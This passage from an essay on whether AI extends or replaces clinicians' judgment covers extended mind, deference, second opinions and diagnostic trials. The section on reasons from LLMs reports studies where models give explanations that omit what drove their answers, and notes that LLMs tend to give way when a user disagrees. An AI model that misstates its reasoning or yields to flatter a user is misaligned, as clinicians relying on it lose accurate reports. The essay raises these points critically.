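Many clinicians also don't automatically endorse AI outputs. In the survey by Darla and colleagues, 79% of emergency and intensive care staff agreed that understanding how AI generates its outputs increases trust, but only 47% agreed that AI systems give reliable and accurate insights. One nurse said, "I only trust AI 50%", and described still going through the reasoning and applying it to the situation. By Clark's standard, AI is not part of this nurse's mind. It would come closer to being part of the mind of a colleague who accepted every output on sight, even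 though only the nurse is exercising judgment. Automatic endorsement helps Otto's notebook count as part of his mind, but accepting an AI's diagnosis that way looks like a lapse.

The conflict eases because Clark and Chalmers offered the four conditions to explain when a person has an extended *belief*. Otto needs a settled fact to act on from his notebook, as Inga does from her memory. Judging means deciding what to accept, and good physicians hold back from accepting even their own ideas right away. Physicians who anchor are, in effect, automatically endorsing their own first thought.

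The parity principle supports the same conclusion. If "mesenteric ischemia" had simply occurred to the physician, people would call it a hunch and expect the physician to go back and examine the patient. Even if an LLM's suggestion is treated as one of the physician's own thoughts, it needs at least that much checking.

Automatic endorsement isn't always a lapse, however. A physician can let a program add up a CHA2DS2-VASc score and accept the sum without redoing it, because the physician still has to decide what a score of 4 means for someone who falls often and bleeds easily. Automatic acceptance becomes a problem when the output is the decision itself. Even then, a physician who knows that a program has an excellent record may have good reason to accept its diagnosis, though the diagnosis still isn't the physician's own.

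Clark's more recent *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) holds that people naturally build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in nonbiological resources. That may well be true, and it's a fair answer to anyone who thinks relying on a machine is unnatural. But hybr
ids can be good or bad at catching their own mistakes. A committed believer in the extended mind could say that the physician and the LLM form one mind, which made the diagnosis, so nothing was replaced, but describing it that way would not make the patient any safer.

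### Four tests of extension

Nobody can directly observe whether a clinician's own reasoning determined a decision. Four tests might serve instead: whether the clinician can give the reasons for it, whether it would change if those reasons did, whether the clinician can detect and correct errors, and whether the clinician chose the question.

A test of judgment that requires clinicians to give their reasons excludes some excellent judgment. *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews with a survey of 39 physicians and found that core parts of their reasoning, especially those spanning several visits, remain largely implicit. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) describes neonatal intensive care nurses who correctly picked out infants developing life-threatening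 infections without seeing blood results, but could not explain how. Researchers later worked out which cues the nurses relied on, some of them the opposite of the signs in adults, and turned them into a training program.

The test also misses cases it should catch, because an LLM can supply fluent reasons with its diagnosis and a physician can repeat them to a colleague without having weighed them. Follow-up questions help, since a physician who has only read the reasons will usually run out of answers sooner.

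Suppose a physician says they ordered a scan because of the patient's irregular pulse and severe pain. If they would have ordered it even with a regular pulse and mild pain, the stated reasons may not have been the real ones.

A physician who always obeys the software could also pass this test. If the pulse had been regular, the software might have made a different recommendation, and the physician would have followed it. Distinguishing obedience from judgment requires changing the facts about the patient while holding the software's output fixed. A training exercise can do this by showing a physician the same recommendation beside findings that no longer support it. The reverse experiment, which changes the recommendation but keeps the findings the same, shows how much the output alone affects the decision.

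Good advice should change some decisions. And sometimes a decision should stay the same even when one of the reasons for it no longer holds. For example, mesenteric ischemia is so dangerous that severe, unexplained pain in an older patient could justify the scan even with a regular pulse. Allowing for these cases, this test follows the definition of extension most closely, because it shows what the decision depends on.

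A clinician who couldn't discover that the software was wrong has hardly judged its output. To detect and correct an error, the clinician needs evidence besides the output, the knowledge to interpret that evidence, enough time, and the authority to overrule the software. For an AI-read ECG, an echocardiogram can supply the evidence.

But supervisors catch mistakes too. A senior physician who would have noticed a trainee's error didn't thereby make the trainee's diagnosis. Similarly, a clinician who passes this test can oversee the software, but the clinician's own reasoning may not have decided the case. The power to overrule the software doesn't guarantee better results either, since a physician can overrule an output that was right.

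Who sets the question helps show whether a tool extends a physician's judgment or replaces it, but it is a poor test on its own. A physician who asks an LLM "What could cause severe pain with a soft abdomen?" has already decided which findings matter, whereas an unprompted alert makes that choice for the physician. But patients also set the question when they ask a doctor what is wrong with them, and they aren't practicing medicine. And a physician who asks "How should I treat this woman's gastritis?" when she doesn't have gastritis would get more help from a program that flagged the possible misdiagnosis than from one that only answered the question.

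### Four programs for one patient

The case of the 74-year-old woman with severe pain, a soft abdomen and an irregular pulse shows how the tests work together. The physician leans toward gastritis. The hospital could be running any of four programs, and either of two physicians could be on duty. The careful physician checks each output against the patient, while the hurried one, with a full waiting room, accepts it without checking.

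Suppose a program plots her blood results, including lactate, which builds up when tissue runs short of oxygen. Her lactate has risen from 1.3 to 1.9 millimoles per liter in three hours, and the chart shades everything below 2 as normal. The careful physician notices the rise, knows that lactate can stay normal early in mesenteric ischemia, and connects the rise with her pulse and pain. The hurried physician sees that the latest value is in the normal range and prescribes an antacid.

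The hurried physician judged badly, but the judgment was still the physician's own, because the program suggested neither gastritis nor an antacid. At most, it labeled the latest value "normal". That label can still do harm if someone takes it to mean that nothing is wrong, so a designer might label the trend as well.

Suppose a program lists gastritis, gallstones, pancreatitis and mesenteric ischemia, in that order, as diagnoses to consider. A careful physician goes back to the patient with the list and asks whether the pain came on suddenly and whether she has ever had a clot. Her answers, together with her soft abdomen, lead the physician to order a scan of the arteries. If her pulse had been regular and the pain had come on slowly after meals for months, the same list might have led to a different decision. The program extends the physician's judgment here because the decision depends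 on the findings.

The hurried physician treats the first item and never reaches the fourth, so the order of the list determines the diagnosis, even though the program only offered possibilities to consider. A list ranked by the danger of missing each diagnosis, with mesenteric ischemia at the top, might have saved this patient even with the hurried physician, but more people with gastritis would also get scans. The list helps neither physician if it omits the right diagnosis.

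A program names one diagnosis, mesenteric ischemia, and recommends a CT angiogram, a scan that uses injected dye to show the arteries. The careful physician asks what supports the diagnosis, examines the patient again, considers whether her kidneys can cope with the dye, and orders the scan. The hurried physician clicks "order". Both place the same order at nearly the same time, and the scan finds the blocked artery.

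The program extended one physician's judgment and replaced the other's, but the patient did equally well with either, so replacing a physician's judgment doesn't necessarily make care worse. The hurried physician, whose judgment was replaced, was also a few minutes faster, which matters when part of the gut is losing its blood supply.

The two physicians act differently when the program is wrong. Suppose it diagnoses gastritis and recommends an antacid. The careful physician sees that gastritis explains neither the irregular pulse nor pain this severe in a soft abdomen, and orders the scan anyway. The hurried physician sends the patient home. If the program is right about 95 of every 100 such patients, an audit of those 95 might find no difference between the physicians. Whether either had used their own judgment would show only in the other five cases and in any where the careful physician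 wrongly overruled good advice.

When a program orders a scan and the scan goes ahead without review, the patient is on her way to the scanner by the time the physician opens the record, so reading it carefully can't change the decision to scan. The physician can still interpret the result with a surgeon and talk with the patient about an operation. Software that has replaced judgment at one step may therefore still leave plenty of room for the physician's judgment at the next.

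Small changes in design also matter. Suppose the program holds each order for ten minutes so that a physician can cancel it. This puts a human in the loop in some sense, and a careful physician will use the time to review the case. But if a hurried physician lets the ten minutes pass without reviewing it, the program is effectively autonomous for that patient.

Or suppose the department's physicians themselves wrote the rule that the software should order an urgent scan for anyone over 60 with sudden severe abdominal pain, a soft abdomen and an irregular pulse. The software then carries out a judgment that clinicians made earlier, for reasons they could state. Their earlier judgment resembles Otto's past endorsement, and the software can reasonably be said to extend the department's judgment, although nobody weighed this particular woman's case. The resemblance weakens if a neural network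 places the orders, because the physicians may have approved the network but could not have said in advance which patients it would pick or why.

A tool's design limits how much judgment its user can exercise. The plotting program leaves nearly all the judging to whoever reads the chart, and the ordering program leaves no room for it until the scan is done. With tools between these extremes, physicians can still use their own judgment, but some designs make that easier than others. A list requires the physician to do something before there is a decision, whereas a single recommendation offers a finished decision that takes extra work not to simply accept. Automation bias, people's general tendency to accept a machine's output, makes accepting it more likely.

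### Supporting the steps instead of supplying the answer

Sokol and colleagues think developers have concentrated on the wrong kind of program. They call "decision support" a misnomer for software that gives clinicians ready-made conclusions, which compete with the clinicians' own judgment. In their view, adding an explanation and an "accept" button changes little, because the clinician is still left only to approve or reject the conclusion.

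They call this arrangement assistance and distinguish it from augmentation, in which the person does the task and the machine helps with parts of the thinking. For example, the software might set out several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each, rather than recommend one. They also call augmentation "machine-in-the-loop", a deliberate reversal of "human in the loop".

Their main example is sepsis in children, and one of their complaints is that a program can ignore how a patient has changed over time. A child who is getting worse and a child who is recovering can have identical measurements at a given moment. A program that looks only at that moment will give both the same prediction, although one may soon need intensive care and the other may be ready to go home. Yi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Their physicians followed patients across visits and kept reinterpreting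 earlier events, while AI-written notes often left out that history.

Sokol and colleagues suggest some fairly concrete remedies. Software could project how a patient's condition might develop under different treatments. If a test result is missing, the software could show what would follow from each possible result, without guessing the value. "Cognitive forcing" would interrupt a quick conclusion by pointing to evidence against it or to a rival diagnosis. Software could also show how common a disease is to begin with, help the physician revise that figure as findings come in, and report afterward how the case turned out.

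For the woman with abdominal pain, such a program might prompt the physician to identify the findings that gastritis doesn't explain. It could then help calculate how one of those findings changes the chance of mesenteric ischemia, starting from the one-in-fifty estimate, or odds of 1 to 49. If pain out of proportion to the examination is ten times as common in patients with ischemia as in patients with other causes of pain, the odds become 10 to 49, or a chance of about 17%. The physician can question the starting figure or the factor of ten, or add the irregular pulse and see how the result changes. The physician knows what went into the estimate and still has to decide whether 17% justifies the scan.

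This design does well on all four tests. The physician knows the reasons because they supplied or checked them, can see the result change when a reason changes, has several chances to spot a mistake, and started with a question of their own. The design also gives the physician practice in diagnosis, which might slow the loss of skill that Hernández-Orallo and Vold fear. Miller and Masarie had a similar idea when they rejected the "Greek Oracle" model.

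Sokol and colleagues propose a research direction, however, and offer little evidence that software of this kind improves patients' health. They also assume that replacing people is "counterproductive at best and harmful at worst", which is a large part of what the two sides dispute. Their own comparison with MRI scanners makes that assumption look less secure. They point out that physicians safely use the scanners without understanding the physics, because manufacturers, regulators and technicians are responsible for the machines' reliability. Someone could ask why the same arrangement wouldn't be enough for a program that diagnoses.

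One argument that interpretation must stay with the clinician is that many clinical problems have no single best solution. This is persuasive when the question is whether a frail 74-year-old should have surgery, because the choice depends on what she is willing to go through. The argument is weaker for whether her artery is blocked, which has a right answer that a scan can reveal.

Supporting each step also takes time, and hurried physicians have the least to spare. A hurried physician shown three projected outcomes and a set of probabilities may simply pick the most likely one and move on, using the program as a ranked list again.

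## Whether AI is a tool, an adviser or an authority

Physicians act every day on conclusions they didn't reach themselves. A surgeon may operate on a woman with abdominal pain because a radiologist has reported a blocked artery. An oncologist usually plans chemotherapy from the pathologist's report without looking at the slide, and few family doctors who follow a blood pressure guideline have read the trials behind it. This is deference, which means adopting another's conclusion because of its source, without working through the reasons. Hardly anyone thinks these physicians have given up their judgment by deferring.

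When a surgeon relies on a radiologist's report, the radiologist's judgment replaces the surgeon's on whether the artery is blocked, but the surgeon still decides whether the patient should have an operation. Neither "extending judgment" nor "replacing judgment" describes this practice well. If a surgeon may defer to a radiologist, anyone who objects to a scan-reading program because the surgeon didn't read the scan needs to identify a relevant difference between the program and the radiologist.

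AI might then be an adviser, whose conclusion the physician weighs, or an authority, whose conclusion the physician adopts in place of their own. In either role, it could also be a tool. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that the categories "scientific instrument" and "expert" can overlap. They defend comparing AI to experts without claiming that it is one. In their view, the comparison shows only that AI can be a source of authority and trust.

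### A second opinion from a machine

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, start from medicine's existing practice of seeking second opinions. Patients ask for one when they doubt a diagnosis, physicians ask colleagues for one when they are unsure, and some health systems require one, as Germany does in breast cancer screening. The physician in charge makes the final diagnosis but can't dismiss the second opinion without justification.

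Two physicians who disagree are normally peers, equally well placed to judge the question from the same evidence. On the "equal weight" view, each should count the other's opinion as much as their own and become less confident. They then exchange reasons until one persuades the other or both see that they need more evidence.

Kempt and Nagel deny that AI can take a colleague's place in this exchange, because the program won't respond to the physician's reasons. Techniques such as LIME, which estimates which features of a case most influenced an output, help somewhat, but the physician has to work out what those features mean medically. Adjusting the program until its answer looks sensible would only confirm what the physician already believed. The physician can therefore neither refute the output nor follow it for reasons of their own.

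Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, suggest software that responds only after the physician has made a diagnosis, because a physician who sees the AI's answer first could work backward to a diagnosis that fits it. Under their "rule of disagreement", the diagnosis stands if the AI agrees with it, and another physician has to give a second opinion if the AI contradicts it. They accept that the rule gives up some of AI's speed, and they would not apply it where no doctor is available.

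Kempt and Nagel defend the rule with an analogy. A physician consults a colleague with an excellent record, who gives a different diagnosis and then dies before the two can discuss it. They think the physician may not simply adopt the diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But a hospital wouldn't discard a pathologist's report because the pathologist had since died. The report would still be evidence, and the pathologist's record would still show how good it was. The physician can no longer ask the colleague questions, which is a reason to look further. The colleague also can't answer for a mistake, but that is a separate problem from whether the diagnosis is good evidence.

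### Reasons from an LLM

Kempt and Nagel wrote about programs that returned a label or a probability. A physician can now ask an LLM why it suggested a blocked artery, tell it that the pulse was regular on a second examination, and get a revised answer with reasons. Kempt and Nagel's claim that machines don't respond to reasons doesn't hold for LLMs, though it still holds for a neural network that only scores ECGs.

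However, the reasons an LLM gives for an answer may not be the ones that produced it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave LLMs sample questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then tended to pick the first option on new questions, and they explained their choices without mentioning the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and found that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a physician at the bedside can't check whether the stated reasons produced the answer.

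People also give reasons that didn't drive their decisions, and the neonatal nurses who recognized infections couldn't give theirs at all. For a single patient, it often doesn't matter whether a stated reason drove the LLM's answer, because the physician can check the reason itself, for example that lactate can stay normal early in mesenteric ischemia. It matters more for later patients. If the LLM's answer actually depended on how one hospital writes its notes, the LLM would fail at hospitals that write them differently, and its sensible medical explanations would give no warning of this.

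LLMs tend to change their answers when a user disagrees. A physician who argues with one until it agrees has done much the same as adjusting a program until its answer looks right. But because an LLM can argue, unlike a silent program, the physician may believe that they won the argument on its merits.

### Agreement and shared mistakes

The rule of disagreement requires no check when a physician and an AI agree. Jongsma and Sand, in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement should require as much justification as disagreement, since both the physician and the AI can be wrong. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, add that such "false confirmation" can strengthen a physician's mistaken belief. False confirmation is more frequent when the physician and the AI tend to make the same mistakes.

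An invented example shows how much this matters. Of 1,000 patients with a suspected blocked artery, half have one. The physician is right 90% of the time and the AI 95%, both for patients with a blockage and for those without, and their errors are independent.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right | 855 | 45 |
| Physician wrong | 95 | 5 |

The physician and the AI agree about 860 patients and are wrong about 5 of them, or 1 in 172. If the AI instead made mistakes only where the physician does, perhaps because it learned from physicians' labels, they would agree about 950 patients and be wrong about 50 of them, or 1 in 19. Both would be as accurate as before, but their agreement would be much weaker evidence that they are right.

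For the same reason, answers from several copies of one model don't count as separate opinions. A patient who takes her records to another hospital may unknowingly get an answer from the same LLM. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, Sparrow and Hatherley (2019) expect many hospitals to end up using the same system, because they will feel obliged to buy the best one, and the system with the most users will collect the most data and improve fastest. They write that an incompetent physician might harm dozens of patients, while a faulty AI could affect hundreds of thousands. They recommend running more than one system but expect this to be expensive and sometimes impossible. Even rival products may make the same mistakes if their developers trained them on similar data.

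Physicians aren't fully independent of each other either. They learn from the same textbooks, and a mistaken guideline can mislead the whole profession. A developer can correct an AI's mistake everywhere at once, which nobody can do with physicians' habits. But someone has to notice the mistake first, and that is harder when every available opinion contains it.

Independence also determines whether Kempt and Nagel's rule works. The physician and the AI in the table disagree about 140 patients, and always following the AI gives the right answer for 95 of them. If a second physician, as accurate as the first and independent of both, breaks each tie, the majority is right for 126. This gives 981 correct answers out of 1,000, against 950 for the AI alone. If the second physician always copies the first one's answer, the majority is right for only 45 of the 140, and the rule does no better than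 the first physician working alone. The rule no longer does better than always following the AI once the second physician copies the first in about four of every ten disputed cases.

Hospitals that adopt the rule should therefore have the second physician assess the patient before hearing either answer. Even then, the second assessment wouldn't be fully independent, because some cases are hard for everyone.

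### Adopting a verdict or weighing it

Kempt and Nagel argue that AI falls short of being a peer. Other philosophers ask whether it could be an epistemic authority, a source much better placed than oneself to know about some subject. Rico Hauswald takes up this question in *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025). Lange's *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) associates him with a kind of account on which a source qualifies by being in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, so it might not need beliefs of its own.

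Mizrahi (2025) objects in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that a source can't be an epistemic authority if it can't take responsibility or be held accountable. That may be a good reason not to call AI an authority. But a patient has an interest in getting the right diagnosis as well as in having someone answer for a wrong one, and a source that can't answer for its mistakes could still help her get the right diagnosis.

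If an AI is an authority, a physician has to decide how to treat its answers. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued for preemption, the view that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons and not simply be added to them. The main argument for preemption is that a person who defers to the authority will be right more often. In the table, a physician who always adopts the AI's answer is right for 950 patients, while one who overrules the AI in a random half of their disagreements is right for 925. Overruling improves the result only if the physician can pick out disagreements in which they are right more than half the time.

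Lange rejects preemption for AI, in which the system's verdict replaces the physician's own reasons. The physician may know something that was left out of the AI's verdict, and a good record can lead users to assume that nothing was left out. Sparrow and Hatherley give the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients overdoses. Its operators disregarded troubling signs in the patients because they had come to trust the machine over their own expertise. Lange adds that a physician who drops their own reasons for an unexplained verdict has no reasons left, and that AI systems don't show hesitation or self-doubt as people do. The last point is dated, since LLMs often express doubt, although not always when they should.

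Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which the AI's output is one weighty reason among the physician's own. In practice, the user should withhold or revisit deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- Evidence points to systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't consider.

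Otherwise, the user defers. This brings Lange's view close to the one it rejects, because a physician who finds none of the four exceptions adopts the AI's answer without weighing anything against it. But the physician still has to keep looking for exceptions, which Lange expects to protect clinicians' skills. Looking for exceptions also depends on those skills, and a physician who defers in nearly every case may get too little practice to recognize an exception when it comes.

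Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI can be an expert, because expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI lacks. They argue that when a person uses an AI successfully, the two form a "hybrid" agent that can be both an expert and an authority. This is reasonable advice for a patient deciding whom to consult, but it is less helpful to physicians, who are part of the hybrid and have to decide what to do when the AI's answer differs from their own.

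### Believing an opaque system

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma defend relying on systems whose workings nobody can follow. They draw on reliabilism, the theory that people have good grounds for a belief if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing any optics.

Their version, computational reliabilism, applies this theory to computers. A physician has good grounds for believing an AI's output if there is enough evidence that the system is reliable. Durán and Jongsma name four sources of such evidence. Developers can check that the program works as designed and that its outputs match reality. They can also vary the inputs or assumptions and see whether the results still hold. The other two sources are the system's past successes and failures, and the expert knowledge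 that went into building and assessing it. None of this requires anyone to follow how the system reached a particular answer.

Physicians already prescribe drugs without fully understanding how they work. Sparrow and Hatherley repeat the ethicist Alex John London's comparison with aspirin, which physicians prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism, and lithium, which stabilizes mood for reasons nobody is certain of. If this is acceptable for a drug, it's hard to see why a reliable AI should be ruled out because it is unexplained.

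The comparison also shows how much evidence the argument needs. A new drug must go through trials before physicians can prescribe it, whereas many hospitals were using the Epic sepsis score before outside researchers found how many cases it missed. Computational reliabilism does not support an untested system, or one that developers tested on very different patients.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between believing an output, such as that the woman's artery is blocked, and acting on it. Sparrow and Hatherley add that patients now expect to share in treatment decisions, and that an opaque system may contain hidden value judgments the patient would reject. Opacity is therefore a bigger problem when an AI recommends a treatment than when it reports a blocked artery.

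### Reliance without trust

In *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, Hatherley distinguishes trust from reliance. People can rely on anything that behaves predictably, but trust also involves expecting someone to care about the person who depends on them, or at least to honor a commitment. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated the difference with Immanuel Kant's neighbors, who could tell the time by his daily walk. If Kant had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he wouldn't have betrayed them, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. On this account patients can't trust AI, and Hatherley warns that there may be less trust in medical care if patients have to rely on AI for their medical decisions.

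*We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* (Koskinen, 2023) describes a similar problem in research. Scientists depend on colleagues' work that they can't check, and philosophers largely agree that this dependence requires trust between people who can be held accountable for what they do.

One argument is that the patient doesn't have to trust the AI, only her physician, who relies on it as on the laboratory's potassium analyzer. This works well while the AI answers narrow questions. If it makes most of the decisions, the patient's trust amounts to believing that her physician or hospital chose a good system and would notice if it failed. She is still trusting people, but her trust in them is more limited than she may think.

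Hatherley's distinction also doesn't show that relying on AI leads to worse decisions. In fact, he and Sparrow write in their joint paper that where machines bring about better outcomes than people in the same task, "it will be obligatory to defer to the machines". The two papers together imply that physicians could have a duty to rely on something that nobody can trust. The two positions are compatible, but they mean that patients may lose something they value even as their outcomes improve.

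Sparrow and Hatherley exclude some questions from this duty, such as whether to pursue a longer life at the risk of losing one's dignity. They argue that people should take moral advice on such questions seriously only from someone who stands behind it, which a machine can't do. They call for further work on how much weight physicians should give machine advice more generally.

### A disagreement that argument can't settle

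Pozzi and colleagues describe a 75-year-old patient with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in one of the minor arteries of the lung. Untreated clots in the lung can kill, but small ones like this may not need treatment. The usual treatment is an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing but can cause bleeding. This patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose. Dr. Parker, an experienced doctor, prefers to give no anticoagulant and monitor the patient closely.

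In the original case, PE-TER performs about as well as clinicians. Suppose instead that it has a better record than they do, and that Dr. Parker has reviewed its reasons and still disagrees.

Pozzi and colleagues criticize all the standard responses. Deferring to the AI would ignore what Dr. Parker has learned by talking to the patient, who looks stable and is afraid of anticoagulants after a bad experience. Many guidelines require that clinicians be able to overrule an AI but rarely specify when, and overruling a machine can do harm. At the Alton Towers amusement park in 2015, five people were seriously injured on a roller coaster after staff overrode its computerized safety system. Finding a second physician takes time, and that physician may suggest a third treatment.

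They recommend treating the disagreement as information. Dr. Parker could look for more evidence or reconsider the options, and might settle on a short course of the drug. More evidence would certainly help, such as an ultrasound of the patient's legs, which could show whether there are other clots that might travel to the lung. The short course is more doubtful, since it could expose the patient to bleeding without giving enough protection. Dr. Parker would need some reason to choose it besides its being a compromise between the two proposals.

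It helps to ask why Dr. Parker's judgment differs from PE-TER's recommendation. If PE-TER never received the information about the patient's fear and present condition, Lange's fourth exception applies, and Dr. Parker can enter that information and see whether the recommendation changes. If the difference is over whether a clot is worse than a bleed, PE-TER's record of accurate predictions doesn't show which priorities are right. Ben-Moshe writes in the Blog of the APA essay that patients have authority over their own values, so which outcome is worse is largely for the patient to decide.

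The remaining disagreements are about facts, such as how likely the clot is to grow. If PE-TER has the same evidence as Dr. Parker, has proved accurate in patients like this one, and has a better record on this question, Dr. Parker's confidence is a poor reason to reject its estimate, because clinicians who overrule an AI often feel confident whether they are right or wrong. Dr. Parker should adopt PE-TER's estimate unless they can name something specific that it has missed.

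A physician can accept the AI's estimate without following its recommendation. In the table of 1,000 patients, the AI was right in 95 of the 140 disagreements, or about 68%. That is well below its overall accuracy of 95%, because most of its correct answers came in cases where the physician agreed. Suppose the AI finds no blocked artery and the physician thinks there is one. The physician should accept that the AI is probably right, but the patient still has a 32% chance of a blockage that could kill her, which is more than enough to justify another scan. If no further test is available and a mistake in either direction would do equal harm, the physician should follow the AI's advice.

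## What trials show when clinicians decide with AI

The practical value of AI advice depends on how often clinicians accept it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A physician who always did both would do better than either the AI or an unaided physician, but no physician can do so reliably. Researchers have measured how often clinicians do each in a series of trials, at first with written cases and more recently with patients.

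### Friedman's theorem

In 2009 Charles Friedman, a biomedical informatics specialist, proposed the idea that a person working in partnership with an information resource is better than the same person unassisted. He called this the field's "fundamental theorem", but it has no proof and is more a statement of what the field should aim for.

*Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), published in BMJ Digital Health & AI, argues that recent results contradict Friedman's theorem, because AI alone has outperformed people who had access to the same AI. But the article restates the theorem as the claim that a human and a computer together will outperform either alone, whereas Friedman compared the team only with the unaided person. His version still holds if a team does better than the unaided physician but worse than the computer alone.

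In *Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era*, Payne, Chen and Longhurst (2026) deliberately adopt a stronger version. They propose that a health system that keeps learning, and keeps improving how people and AI work together, will outperform humans or AI alone. They offer no data, and their version is hard to refute because whenever a team does worse than the AI alone, the result can be blamed on collaboration that still needs improving.

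An invented example shows how a team can satisfy Friedman's version and fail the stronger one. Clinicians see 400 patients. Their first diagnosis is right for 75% of them, the AI's is right for 90%, and the clinicians' errors are independent of the AI's.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right at first | 270 | 30 |
| Clinician wrong at first | 90 | 10 |

The clinicians then see the AI's answer. Those who were wrong at first accept correct advice 60% of the time, which fixes 54 of the 90 mistakes. Those who were right at first accept wrong advice 30% of the time, which turns 9 of the 30 correct diagnoses into errors. The team ends up right for 270 + 54 + 21 = 345 patients, or 86.25%, compared with 75% for the clinicians alone and 90% for the AI alone.

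Clinicians rejected correct advice for 36 patients, a bigger loss than the 9 patients whose clinicians were misled. Even if no clinician had been misled, the team would have been right for only 354 patients, against 360 for the AI alone. With the other figures unchanged, the clinicians would have to accept about 77% of the correct advice to match the AI.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, in medicine and many other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Adding AI tended to help people who were already more accurate than the AI, but adding people to a more accurate AI tended to make results worse. The losses were mostly in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, went better.

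*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* uses this pattern to argue that keeping a physician in the loop to correct the AI is likely to make results worse. Medical Economics adds the example of chess, where by 2017 programs playing alone had surpassed even the best teams of people and programs. Chess differs from medicine, though, in that both players see the whole board. The meta-analysis concerns accuracy, so it is relevant to what medicine might lose or gain by replacing clinicians' judgment with AI, but it can't show whether the people in the losing teams used their judgment badly or had stopped using it.

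### Physicians and LLMs on the same cases

The best-known medical trial, by Ethan Goh and colleagues, dates from 2024 and is mostly of historical interest because it used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the design. Fifty physicians, 26 fully trained and 24 in residency, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders awarded points for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

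Physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

This result was disappointing for extension because the graders scored reasoning as well as answers, and GPT-4 hardly changed the physicians' reasoning. The physicians weren't substituting its judgment for their own either, since they would have scored much higher if they had simply copied it. However, Goh's team had given GPT-4 the complete case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians had no training in how to use it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that other recent work suggests larger benefits when physicians are trained first.

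*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that an LLM's list of possible diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less experienced physicians but not that of specialists. This is consistent with the list filling gaps in physicians' knowledge. The gains shrank markedly when the LLM's answers were biased, and the less experienced physicians presumably had less knowledge to check those answers against.

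GPT-4 did help physicians with treatment decisions. In April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues reported in Science on five cases about what to do next, such as choosing antibiotics or planning end-of-life care. Physicians with conventional resources scored 34%, according to Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial*. Seampoint's *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* reports that physicians with GPT-4 scored 41% and GPT-4 alone scored 42%, and concludes that the physicians contributed nothing.

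Physicians who copied GPT-4's answers would match its score, but so would physicians who used their own judgment and improved some answers while spoiling others, with no overall benefit. A matching score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 replaced their judgment. Telling the two apart would require comparing each physician's answers with GPT-4's, case by case.

Brodeur's team mainly tested a newer model, OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored 89% on the same five cases. The part of the study that attracted most attention used 76 patients from a Boston hospital's emergency room. The model and two experienced physicians each read the patients' records, as text, at three points between arrival and admission. Angelo (2026) reports in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians* that the researchers didn't clean up the records. Two other physicians then graded the diagnoses without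 knowing which came from the model.

At triage, when the record held little more than vital signs and a few sentences from a nurse, the model gave the right or a very close diagnosis for 67% of patients, against 50% to 55% for the physicians. By admission, the model's share had risen to 81.6% (62 of 76 patients), compared with 78.9% (60 patients) for one physician and 69.7% for the other. The blogger allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the model's lead was largest when information was scarcest, and that physicians don't act on a triage diagnosis alone. They also order tests, examine the patient and see how treatment works. That is a fair point, but some emergency treatment can't wait for more information.

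The model did less well in other parts of the study. Seampoint notes that o1-preview was no better than GPT-4, attending physicians or residents at naming the dangerous diagnoses that a physician must not miss. Its lead on a set of classic unpublished cases wasn't statistically significant. Brodeur also said that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do harm.

No physician in the emergency room comparison worked with the model, so the result concerns only accuracy. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Narang (2026) that it validated diagnostic performance but didn't show a difference in patient care. The result also understates what current models can do, because OpenAI released o1-preview a year and a half before the paper came out and has since replaced it with much stronger models. The two physicians' scores are less reliable than the model's, because another pair might have done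 noticeably better or worse.

### Who gathers the facts

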